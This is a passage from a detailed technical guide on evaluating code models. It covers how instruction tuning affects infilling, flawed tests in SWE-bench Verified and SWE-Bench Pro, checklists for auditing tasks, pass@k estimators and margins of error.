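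Three of the five benchmarks test infilling: the single-line version of HumanEval-Infilling, SAFIM, and a set of 2,557 missing lines from ClassEval, a collection of 100 hand-written Python classes. On the ClassEval set, the model's line must match the original exactly, so a different but equally good line fails. The other two test completion: BigCodeBench-Complete and a set of 396 ClassEval methods that the model must write from a description. Each cell shows the base score, then the tuned score.

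| Model | HumanEval-Infilling | SAFIM | ClassEval lines | BigCodeBench-Complete | ClassEval methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 43.4 → 61.9 | 39.6 → 40.2 | 74.9 → 67.4 | 26.2 → 29.6 | 37.9 → 48.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 71.0 → 61.9 | 48.0 → 46.4 | 79.9 → 74.9 | 39.7 → 46.5 | 35.9 → 58.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 73.3 → 54.9 | 62.9 → 55.3 | 82.5 → 78.8 | 51.8 → 57.5 | 36.1 → 63.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 73.0 → 70.3 | 69.7 → 57.4 | 84.2 → 80.1 | 54.6 → 59.9 | 54.8 → 59.6 |
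| DeepSeek 1.3B | 62.0 → 24.1 | 47.5 → 26.8 | 72.9 → 70.9 | 27.2 → 28.3 | 30.3 → 36.6 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 67.8 → 47.0 | 60.3 → 23.6 | 78.3 → 77.5 | 38.5 → 41.1 | 47.5 → 57.8 |
| DeepSeek 33B | 68.0 → 70.6 | 64.3 → 11.0 | 79.9 → 79.5 | 47.0 → 49.4 | 56.6 → 60.4 |

All 14 completion scores rose after tuning, while 18 of the 21 infilling scores fell. The researchers think tuning makes models better at using the plain-language descriptions in completion prompts but worse at fitting code between two existing pieces. On SAFIM, the drop in score grew with model size in both families.

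Tuning changed which tasks the models solved as well as how many. Of SAFIM's 17,720 tasks, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model solved 2,823 that its tuned version missed, and the tuned version solved 643 that the base model missed. On BigCodeBench-Complete, the base model alone solved 72 tasks and the tuned model alone solved 130. A paired test, which uses only the tasks that only one of the two versions solved, found a significant difference in 19 of the 20 Qwen comparisons and 8 of the 15 DeepSeek comparisons.

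Some of the DeepSeek results contradict each other. On HumanEval-Infilling, the smallest model's score falls from 62.0% to 24.1% after instruction tuning, but in the paired results the tuned version solved 103 tasks that the base version failed, while the base version solved only 48 that the tuned version failed. The scores and paired results also disagree about which version is better for the 6.7-billion-parameter model on that benchmark and for the two larger models on BigCodeBench-Complete. They agree for the Qwen models and for both families on SAFIM, so those results are better evidence for the tax.

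Two of the researchers sorted samples of 50 failures from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen pair and the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek pair into four categories: superfluous code, irrelevant text, stray special markers and code that did the wrong thing. On SAFIM, superfluous code rose from 10% to 58% of DeepSeek's failures after tuning, but stayed at 22% for Qwen. On the ClassEval methods, it rose from 34% to 98% for DeepSeek and from 6% to 48% for Qwen. Most failures on BigCodeBench-Complete were still code that did the wrong thing.

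Automatic checks on all the outputs showed a similar change. The largest DeepSeek model added a function or class definition to 1.0% of its infilling outputs before tuning and 17.4% afterwards.

The clearest exception to the tax is the smallest Qwen model, which gained almost 19 points on HumanEval-Infilling after tuning. Chang and colleagues suggest that it may have memorised some solutions, but they can't check this without the training data. The base model's score is suspiciously low, 19 points below that of the slightly smaller DeepSeek base model, so a formatting problem may have lowered it.

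Both model families date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers chose them partly because they offer matching base and tuned versions in several sizes. The tax in these older models is a poor guide to the tax in current ones, because current base versions may already have been trained on instructions or agent work.

### Lost ability or an unfamiliar format

A tuned model could do badly at infilling because it has lost the skill, because it no longer handles the infilling markers well, or because it no longer stops in the right place. Ahmad and colleagues' results help separate these explanations. The team first tested the tuned Qwen models with ordinary requests, then trained both the base and tuned versions on about a million infilling examples phrased as requests. The table combines the team's scores on single-line HumanEval-Infilling tasks with those reported by Chang and colleagues.

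| Model | Infilling markers | Ordinary request, cleaned | Request after extra training, raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, base | 71.0 | not tested | 89.3 |
| 7B, tuned | 61.9 | 53.3 | 91.6 |
| 14B, base | 73.3 | not tested | 87.0 |
| 14B, tuned | 54.9 | 46.7 | 91.7 |
| 32B, base | 73.0 | not tested | 93.9 |
| 32B, tuned | 70.3 | 77.0 | 94.8 |

After the same extra training, the tuned models slightly outscored the base models at all three sizes. Instruction tuning had therefore done no lasting damage to this skill. But the extra training was long enough that the tuned models could have relearned something they had lost, so the result does not prove that instruction tuning left the skill intact.

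Chang and colleagues' tuning experiment also suggests that much of the problem is format. After training on 40% of the second set of instructions, the model scored 37.4% on SAFIM, and after 80% it scored 50.9%, above the untuned model's 48.0%. A model is unlikely to lose and regain that much programming knowledge in such a short period of training, but when it stops generating could easily change. The superfluous code in the sampled failures also fits this explanation.

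For someone choosing a model for an autocomplete tool today, the score is the same whatever the cause, but the cause affects what to do next. If the model has the skill but handles the format badly, better stopping rules or a little training may be enough to fix the problem.

### A fair comparison

A fair comparison of a base model and its tuned version needs at least two runs on the same tasks. In the native run, the base model continues a file and the tuned model receives a request through its chat template. This run shows what each model can do in normal use, but the difference in prompts also affects the scores.

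In the shared run, both models get the same text, without a template. *LLM DNA* (2025), which traces how models are related, argues that this is fairer when comparing base and chat models. But a shared completion prompt still favours the base model, because the tuned model's later training used a different format. A plain-text prompt with a few solved examples is a useful second choice, since both models can follow the pattern.

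If the tuned model wins in both runs, the prompt format is unlikely to explain its lead. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) reports a small example from outside coding. The tuned Qwen2.5 models beat their base versions at every size, both in a plain shared format and with the chat template, although the template greatly increased some scores. If the winner changes between runs, the evaluator should report both results rather than average them.

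The remaining settings should be the same where possible. Zhong and colleagues had to make an exception for Claude models in thinking mode because Anthropic's interface required a higher sampling temperature (more randomness). Anyone publishing a comparison should list such exceptions, along with the exact prompts, templates, extraction code, reasoning settings and length limits.

The results should also include each model's outcome on every task. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen pair on SAFIM, the published scores and paired counts imply roughly this:

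| | Tuned model passes | Tuned model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Base model passes | 9,528 | 2,823 |
| Base model fails | 643 | 4,726 |

The 2,823 tasks that only the base model solved are the best place to look for the cause of the tuned model's lower score. An evaluator can read a random sample of the tuned model's raw outputs on these tasks and sort them into correct code that extraction or clean-up broke, correct code followed by extra output, and code that does the wrong thing. The evaluator should also sort a sample of the base model's outputs on the 643 tasks that only the tuned model solved, because the base model's correct answers can fail because of formatting too.

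## Writing and auditing the tests that grade answers

Even when the harness extracts the code correctly, the tests can accept an incorrect program (a false pass) or reject a correct one (a false fail). These errors move a model's score in opposite directions, so a benchmark with both can produce a plausible total while misgrading many answers.

One HumanEval problem asks for the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's solution sorted them but converted the result to a set on its last line, and Python sets don't preserve order. HumanEval's tests have answers such as [2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], which happen to come out of a set in the right order, so the solution passed. If both lists are [6, 8, 1], the solution returns the numbers in the wrong order.

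A task in SWE-bench Verified shows the opposite error. Django's date selector crashed when someone submitted a very large year, month or day. The bug report mentions only the crash, but the test requires the selector to return exactly the text "0-0-0". Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that a fix could instead return the submitted values, as the selector already does for other invalid dates, which would stop the crash but fail the test. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), which grades patches against written criteria without running them, gives credit for an alternative fix to this bug that the test rejects.

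### Extra tests for HumanEval

EvalPlus, introduced in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), was an early attempt to reduce false passes by adding tests. Liu, Xia and colleagues gave ChatGPT each problem's reference solution and some of its existing tests, and asked for difficult new inputs. A program then made thousands of small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number, repeating an item in a list or deleting part of a string. They took the reference solution's output on each new input as the correct answer. They also wrote conditions for each problem, such as that a number must be positive, to filter out inputs the problem was not meant to cover.

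Extending the tests raised the average number per problem from 9.6 to 764.1. Across 26 models, the largest drop in pass@k ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k. Some rankings also changed. WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, two open models with 34 billion parameters, scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests but beat it on the extended ones. A smaller set selected from the extended tests, averaging 16.1 per problem, takes less time to run and catches nearly as many wrong answers.

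The method is only as reliable as the reference solutions, and Liu and colleagues found that some of HumanEval's were wrong. It can also fail correct answers. For example, if a docstring doesn't specify what to return for an empty list, a generated test can require whatever the reference solution happens to return.

### Wrong patches that pass SWE-bench

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch that breaks something covered by another file can pass. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) took the accepted patches of three agents on SWE-bench Verified and ran every available test file in each repository. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 percentage points.

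The researchers then had a language model compare each remaining patch with the gold patch and write tests that one would pass and the other would fail. They found that 29.6% of the accepted patches behaved differently from the gold patch. A difference isn't always a mistake, since many bug reports allow more than one sensible fix. The researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 definitely wrong. From these results they estimated that about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong and that the agents' scores were about 6 points too high.

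One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating an ordinary point caused an error about imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This removed the error, but the library would now accept a point that did have an imaginary coordinate. The gold patch corrected the check instead. One extra test that creates such a point would have distinguished the two patches.

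These agents date from 2024, but later results suggest that the problem persists. Aggarwal and Hu summarise a 2026 project, SWE-ABS, that strengthened the tests and applied them to the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. The stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted, and all 30 submissions changed rank. *SWE-Gate* (2026) adds separate tests for constraints that a fix must respect. Of 644 patches that passed the functional tests, 221 failed the constraint tests.

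Automatically written tests need checking as well. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) had four coding agents write checks from specifications for 291 tasks. Depending on the agent, the checks missed a violation on 18% to 35% of the tasks and rejected a correct implementation on 15% to 27%. The test writer's instructions may affect the tests' accuracy. In an experiment in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), tests based on the specification caught every faulty program and rejected no correct ones. Tests from a model told to hunt for edge cases caught 83% of the faulty programs but rejected correct code 68% of the time. The experiment covered only eight small utilities, so the rates may not carry over to larger tasks.

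### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 mainly to remove false fails. The original SWE-bench had tests that rejected correct fixes, ambiguous problem descriptions, and tests whose results depended on the operating system or Python version. OpenAI hired 93 developers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three independent reviews of each. Among other things, they rated how clear the description was and whether the tests might reject a valid solution. The 500 problems without major flaws became the new benchmark.

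By early 2026, the best models still failed about a fifth of these problems. To find out why, OpenAI selected the 138 that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation detail. In one example, a user of pylint, a code checker that can also draw diagrams of a program's classes, wanted the diagrams to include Python's type hints. The pull request that added them also introduced a helper function named `get_annotation`, which the new tests import. The problem description doesn't mention the function, so a model has no particular reason to create it. If a patch adds the type hints without defining `get_annotation`, the import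 fails and none of the tests in that file can run.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one pull request fixed three separate bugs in a SymPy function. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, in which the function misses a root equal to zero, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug and then failed the tests for the other two.

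The 59.4% applies only to the problems that o3 found difficult. It corresponds to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. The audit didn't cover the 362 problems that o3 solved reliably. Because o3 solved them, their tests are less likely to reject correct fixes, but they could still accept wrong ones. If the 82 flawed problems had been impossible, the highest possible score would have been 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best result at the time. Some could evidently be solved, since GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen the solutions in training.

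*PAIChecker* (2026) reviewed all 500 problems for a related defect and found 68 (13.6%) in which the pull request didn't properly match the issue. In 30 of these, the pull request itself was defective, although the benchmark treats it as the correct answer.

### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 repositories in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, and many fixes span several files. Each task description includes requirements and an interface section that lists names and signatures, which should prevent cases like the one from pylint. Within eight months, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

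In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of these tasks too. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected each repository and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number could be higher.

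These figures imply that models pass many of the broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 of the 731 tasks. Even if a model passed every sound task, the rest of its passes would have to come from broken ones:

| Estimate of broken tasks | Sound tasks | Minimum number of broken tasks passed | Share of broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (agents and researcher) | 531 | 56 | 28% |
| 219 (30% of the benchmark) | 512 | 75 | 34% |
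| 249 (engineers) | 482 | 105 | 42% |

These are minimums. If the 30% estimate is right, a model that solved only 90% of the sound tasks would have to pass more than half of the broken ones.

One explanation is that some broken tasks are too easy. The engineers named tests with low coverage as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, while the agent review put the figure at 4.1%. An incomplete fix can pass such tests. A model can also pass strict tests if it happens to make the same choice as the original programmer, which is likely if the choice is an obvious function name. It might also know the original fix from training or find it online during the test. The reviewers may also have misjudged some tasks. OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't work out how much each explanation contributes.

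For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Dan, Da and colleagues later repaired 391 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and discarded another 89. Together, these are 66% of the tasks, a much higher share than OpenAI estimated, partly because they include 223 tasks whose only individual change was to the grading files. For example, some of the old scripts ran the tests for an entire repository when only one package mattered.

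The most common defect in the tasks themselves, found in 141 of them, was that the tests required something the instructions didn't mention. In one task, the program had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The agents followed the instructions, so their programs reported "Sample.app" when they couldn't read an application's name, but the test expected "Sample". None of the agents had solved this task before the researchers added a sentence about removing ".app", and all five systems tested afterward solved it. The researchers also discarded 33 tasks with inadequate tests, including one that a cache function could have passed by always returning false.

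On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested scored 87.2%. These results suggest that defects in the tasks caused many of the earlier failures. They don't show how many, because the repaired instructions give models extra information and the discarded tasks no longer count. The fixes are also older than the models, which may have memorized some of them.

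### Whether strict tests change the ranking

If overly strict tests lowered every model's score by the same amount, the scores would be wrong but the ranking would still be useful. Two studies from late 2026 examined whether the effect is uniform and reached different results.

Aggarwal and Hu had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judge whether a coding task's tests would accept every reasonable fix by competent developers who had seen neither the tests nor the original fix. The models saw only the task's description and tests, and the researchers flagged a task when both models answered no. On 206 tasks where the correct judgment was known, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. The Pro figure is less certain because the researchers had no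 known sound tasks from Pro on which to measure false alarms.

To check the flags, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests for the flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They then regraded 2,186 patches, drawn from the top 30 submissions, that had originally failed the fail-to-pass tests but no regression tests, and 61% now passed. Loosening a test also lets wrong patches through, so they repeated the procedure on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 29% of the patches passed, mostly because of five tasks. In four of those five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

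Some of the 61% are therefore probably wrong too. Counting them all as correct gives an upper limit on the effect: each submission would gain 33 to 60 solved tasks, and 28 of the 30 would change rank, by up to ten places.

*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, October 2026) reported a steadier ranking on a different benchmark. Ding built an audit program that lists and classifies every name, file path and literal value that a scored test depends on, to find those that the description neither states nor lets a reader infer. On held-out examples, 89.2% of the program's flags were correct, and it found 92.9% of the real cases.

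Ding applied the program to SWE-Milestone, which has 98 graded tasks. In 25 of them, at least one test depended on a name or path that an agent could not infer. Across 35 published runs, build units (pieces of a project that compile together) with such a dependency failed 80.6% of the time, against 48.4% for comparable units without one. The affected units might also be harder for other reasons, which could explain part of the difference. To test the effect directly, Ding removed a single hidden name from the reference solution, and in 126 of 128 cases the tests for that unit no longer compiled.

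The affected tests had favoured agents that reproduced the original names. Removing these tests shifted scores within individual repositories but left the overall ranking largely unchanged. The two studies may be compatible. Aggarwal and Hu looked at the top of a crowded leaderboard, where a few extra tasks can move a submission several places, and they gave each submission credit for its own failed patches, whereas Ding removed the same tests for every agent. A large gap between two models is therefore more likely to remain under a cleaner set of tests than a gap of a few points.

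### Checking a new task

Ding also audited four other benchmarks. In those that used release notes or model-written summaries as descriptions, at least a third of the tasks had hidden requirements. In those whose authors had screened the tasks or written them to match their tests, almost none did. Most of these defects are therefore avoidable, and the studies above suggest a procedure for checking a task before release:

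1. List every name, path, value, message and ordering that the tests require. Mark whether the description states it, the existing code settles it, or it is still open. Add the open requirements to the description or loosen the tests. If stating a requirement would give away the solution, drop the task, as Dan and colleagues did.
2. Go through the description and find a test for each requirement that would fail if a patch ignored it. Write the missing tests from the description, without copying incidental behaviour from the gold patch.
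3. Run the grader on patches whose correct grade is already known. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Pigott required the reference solution to receive full marks and the untouched repository to receive zero. Nearly half of the tasks also have alternative, lazy and adversarial patches that the grader must classify correctly.
4. Run the project's full test suite several times in a clean copy of the environment, to catch damage elsewhere in the code and tests that fail at random.
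5. Ask an engineer who has seen neither the tests nor the gold patch to solve the task from the description. Dan and colleagues kept an edited instruction only if such a solution passed the hidden tests.
6. After the first model runs, read the patches that failed only the fail-to-pass tests and a sample of those that passed. For a suspicious pass, look for what *TestJack* (2026) calls a witness test, one that demonstrates which stated requirement the patch breaks.

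For Django's username bug, the patches in step 3 might look like this:

| Patch | Correct grade |
|---|---|
| Gold patch, which changes the end of both patterns | pass |
| No change | fail |
| Keeps the old patterns but adds a separate check for a final line break | pass |
| Corrects only one of the two patterns | fail |
| Rejects every username | fail |

A test that compared the pattern's text with the gold patch would wrongly reject the third patch. The grader also needs to try some valid names, because a test that tried only names ending in a line break would wrongly accept the last patch.

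The last step in the procedure is worth repeating as models improve. Dan and colleagues found 161 suspicious tasks by comparing instructions, tests and reference patches. They found another 39 by reading the failures of strong agents, because some defects became visible only when an agent wrote a reasonable solution and the tests rejected it.

### Publishing the audit

Readers of a leaderboard usually can't tell whether anyone has done these checks. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each published score would come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the developers did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. Developers would also report a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the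 rest. Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders currently can't check.

In the repair of SWE-Bench Pro, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. At an assumed $100 an hour, their work would cost about $40,000, excluding the project team's own time and the cost of running the agents. Reviewing every task several times costs more. SWE-bench Verified required about 5,100 separate reviews, or roughly 2,550 hours if each took half an hour. Automated screening can reduce the work, since Aggarwal and Hu's method needs only two model calls per task. A benchmark's maintainers would have to pay for an audit only once per version, however many models they test, though they would need to update the audit when stronger models expose new defects.

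Publishing hidden requirements also reveals part of the tests. This matters for a benchmark such as ExpertCrowd-SWE, which keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private to limit contamination. Its maintainers could publish the number and type of defects in the private tasks and give full details only for the public ones. They could also add missing requirements to the task descriptions, which would give every model the same information and leave fewer hidden details to disclose.

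## Computing a score and its margin of error

Even with sound tests, a benchmark score is only an estimate. A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and a benchmark contains only a few hundred of the many tasks it could have included. Many gaps between models on leaderboards are smaller than the resulting margin of error.

### Estimating pass@k

If a model answers one task ten times and three answers pass, its estimated pass@1 on that task is 3/10. Pass@5 is the chance that at least one of five answers passes. Generating exactly five answers and checking whether any passes gives a very noisy estimate, because the result is a single yes or no. To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues instead generated 200 answers per HumanEval problem and calculated how often a random group of k of them would include at least one that passes.

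With n answers, of which c pass, there are C(n, k) ways to choose a group of k. A group without a success must come entirely from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) such groups. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

In the example, 21 of the 252 groups of five contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. The benchmark's score is the average of this figure over all its tasks.

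A simpler formula takes 3/10 as the model's true success rate and gives 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ = 0.832. This method is biased low because it amounts to drawing five answers from the pool and putting each one back before the next draw. The same answer can come up more than once, so the group often contains fewer than five separate attempts.

A smaller case makes the bias easy to check. If a model has an even chance of solving a task, its true pass@2 is 0.75. An evaluator who generates two answers will get one of these results:

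| Answers that pass | How often this happens | Simpler formula | Chen and colleagues' estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.625 | 0.75 |

The estimator can still be wrong about a single task. For example, 0.917 would be wrong if the model's true success rate were exactly 0.3. But the estimator's errors tend to cancel out over many tasks, unlike those of the simpler formula.

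The number of possible groups gets very large (for 100 answers out of 200, it has 59 digits), so it is safer to multiply a series of fractions that gives the same result:

```python
from math import prod

def pass_at_k(n, c, k):
    if n - c < k:
        return 1.0
    return 1.0 - prod(1 - k / i for i in range(n - c + 1, n + 1))
```

### Whether the user can pick the right answer

Pass@k reflects real use when there is an easy, reliable way to check each attempt. A developer who already has a test that reproduces a bug can let an agent try five times and keep a patch that passes. Someone using autocomplete has no such test and wants to see one suggestion.

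Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k assumes an oracle that knows the tests and picks the best answer. They measured the effect of removing the oracle on a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions. A single answer passed 37.7% of the time. With 100 answers per problem, at least one passed on 77.5% of the problems, but choosing the answer with the highest average token probability solved only 44.5%. The improvement over a single answer was therefore about a sixth of what it was with the oracle.

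For an agent that works unattended, succeeding every time may matter more. Pass^k measures the chance that all k attempts pass, and is calculated as C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k). With three passes in ten attempts (c = 3, n = 10), pass^2 is 3/45, or about 0.07, and pass^5 is zero.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs on SWE-bench Verified for each combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures. One of the models was DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B tuned for agent work (not to be confused with the DeepSWE benchmark). In one scaffold, it solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. If it had had the same 34.4% chance of solving every task, the last two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together because the model solves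 some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

Two models can also have similar pass@k scores for different reasons, so it helps to also report pass^k. In the base-model tests by Qin and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 24.2% of the tasks at least once in eight runs but solved no task all eight times.

### Temperature and number of samples

Temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one. The best setting depends on k. For a 679-million-parameter model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. At a low temperature, a hundred answers are mostly variations on one idea, so the extra attempts add little. At a higher temperature, the typical answer is slightly worse, but the answers vary more, so it is more likely that at least one passes.

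The choice of k determines what the score measures, while n, the number of answers generated, mainly affects its precision. Reports vary widely in their choice of n. *PythonSaga* (2024) gives the example of StarCoder's developers, who used 200 answers per problem for open models and 20 for models they could only reach through an online service. The scores are comparable on average, but those based on 20 answers are noisier.

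Even at temperature 0, where runs should in theory be identical, rounding errors and the way servers group requests cause small differences that grow over a long task. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B on a Django task that were identical for 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file and inserted the new method in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. Across the study, scores varied at least as much from run to run at temperature 0 as at the models' recommended settings.

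A lower temperature can also change the average. DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one scaffold, while Mistral's Devstral-2 stayed at about 64%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores. If a model answers some true-or-false questions correctly 60% of the time and others 40% of the time, at temperature 0 it will always get the first group right and the second group wrong. The score then depends more on which questions are in the benchmark, and repeated runs can't average that out. It is better to test at the temperature users will have and run each task several times.

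### The margin of error

Miller treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar tasks. If a model passes a share p of N independent tasks, with one attempt at each, the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ N)

For a score of 80% on HumanEval's 164 problems, this is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 164), or about 6 percentage points.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Margin at a score of 80% |
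|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 113 | 7.4 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | 6.1 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 3.5 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 2.9 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

The formula works badly for small benchmarks and for scores near 0% or 100%. Dan and colleagues selected a Hard split of 51 tasks from their repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, and Claude Opus 5 solved 50 of them. The formula gives a range of 94.2% to 101.8%, but a score can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, gives 89.7% to 99.7%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested both methods on simulated benchmarks where they knew the true score. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and common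 statistics libraries can calculate either.

Running each task several times reduces the margin, but only the part that comes from the model's randomness. In one of Miller's examples, where the model's chance of solving a task is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, four answers per task shrink the margin by 29%, and no number of answers can shrink it by more than 42%. The evaluator should average the answers for each task and calculate the margin from those averages. Treating ten answers to each of 164 problems as 1,640 independent results would give a margin of 1.9 points for a score of 80%, which is far too small.

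### Tasks from the same repository

The formula also assumes the tasks are independent, but SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks come from only 11 repositories. Tasks from the same repository share conventions and a build system, which tend to help or hinder a model on all of them. The benchmark therefore provides less information about coding in general than 731 unrelated tasks would.

For groups of equal size m, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r, where r is the correlation between results within a group. SWE-Bench Pro has about 66 tasks per repository, so even a correlation of 0.05 would multiply the variance by 4.3 and raise the margin from 2.9 to 6.0 points. That correlation is only illustrative, and an evaluator would have to estimate the actual value from the results. In a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that correcting for groups tripled the standard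 error.

The correction, known as clustered standard errors, is unreliable when there are few groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that it produced intervals too narrow in small simulated benchmarks, so 11 repositories are probably too few to trust it fully. Publishing the score for each repository lets readers judge whether one project dominates. The same issue affects benchmarks that translate each problem into several programming languages or cut many gaps from the same function, where the group is the original problem.

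Whether the margin of error should account for the choice of repositories depends on the claim. A company testing agents on its own three projects doesn't need to generalise to other projects, but a developer claiming that a model is better at software engineering in general does.

### Comparing two models task by task

Tasks that are hard for one model are usually hard for another. When two models are tested on the same tasks, comparing their results task by task therefore largely cancels out differences in task difficulty. Calculating a separate margin of error for each model's score doesn't account for this.

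Dan and colleagues' data on Kimi K3 provide a small example. They ran the model on the same 642 tasks in two scaffolds, Pi and OpenCode, but the method is the same for two models:

| | OpenCode passes | OpenCode fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pi passes | 610 | 6 |
| Pi fails | 17 | 9 |

OpenCode leads by 11 tasks, or 1.7 points. If we treat the two scores as independent, the margin of error on their difference is 1.9 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

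McNemar's test ignores the 619 tasks where both scaffolds got the same result. If the scaffolds were equally good, each of the other 23 tasks would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin flip. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 6 to 17, in either direction, would then be about 3.5%. This is below the usual 5% threshold, so the paired test detects a difference that the separate margins miss. The evidence is still weak, because Dan and colleagues made nine such comparisons, and one of the nine could well look like this by luck.

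Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated how large a difference on HumanEval has to be to be significant for models that score about 50%. The threshold is 11 points when comparing separate scores, 8 when comparing task by task, and between 2 and 4 when also averaging many answers per task. Wang also compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified. With one answer per task, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, which is inconclusive. After averaging each task's results over five neighbouring checkpoints, it was 3.5 standard errors, which is strong evidence.

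### How many runs and tasks to plan for

Most published agent scores come from a single run. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the same agent ten times and found that the gap between the lowest and highest scores was 2.2 to 6.0 points, with a standard deviation of typically 1.5 points. With that much noise, an evaluator needs about 9 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 runs for a 1-point improvement.

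A score can also stay steady across runs while the set of solved tasks changes. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports that its agent, using GPT-4, scored between 17.3% and 18.7% in six runs on a small version of SWE-bench, but solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once.

Extra runs only show more precisely which model is better on those tasks. To show that it would also be better on new ones, the benchmark needs enough tasks. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, a benchmark needs about 1,000 independent tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Few coding benchmarks are that large, so a suite often can't rank two similar models.

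### One model in several scaffolds

Margins of error don't cover differences in set-up. Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in their own minimal scaffold and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, the scaffold that DeepSWE-preview's developers used to train it. DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% and 34.4%, so Devstral-2 led by 32 points in the first scaffold and roughly tied in the second. The scaffolds have different tools and allow different numbers of tool calls (500 and 100), and the experiment can't show which difference mattered. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code.

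A more recent comparison found smaller effects. In October 2026, Dan and colleagues published these scores for three models on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro:

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

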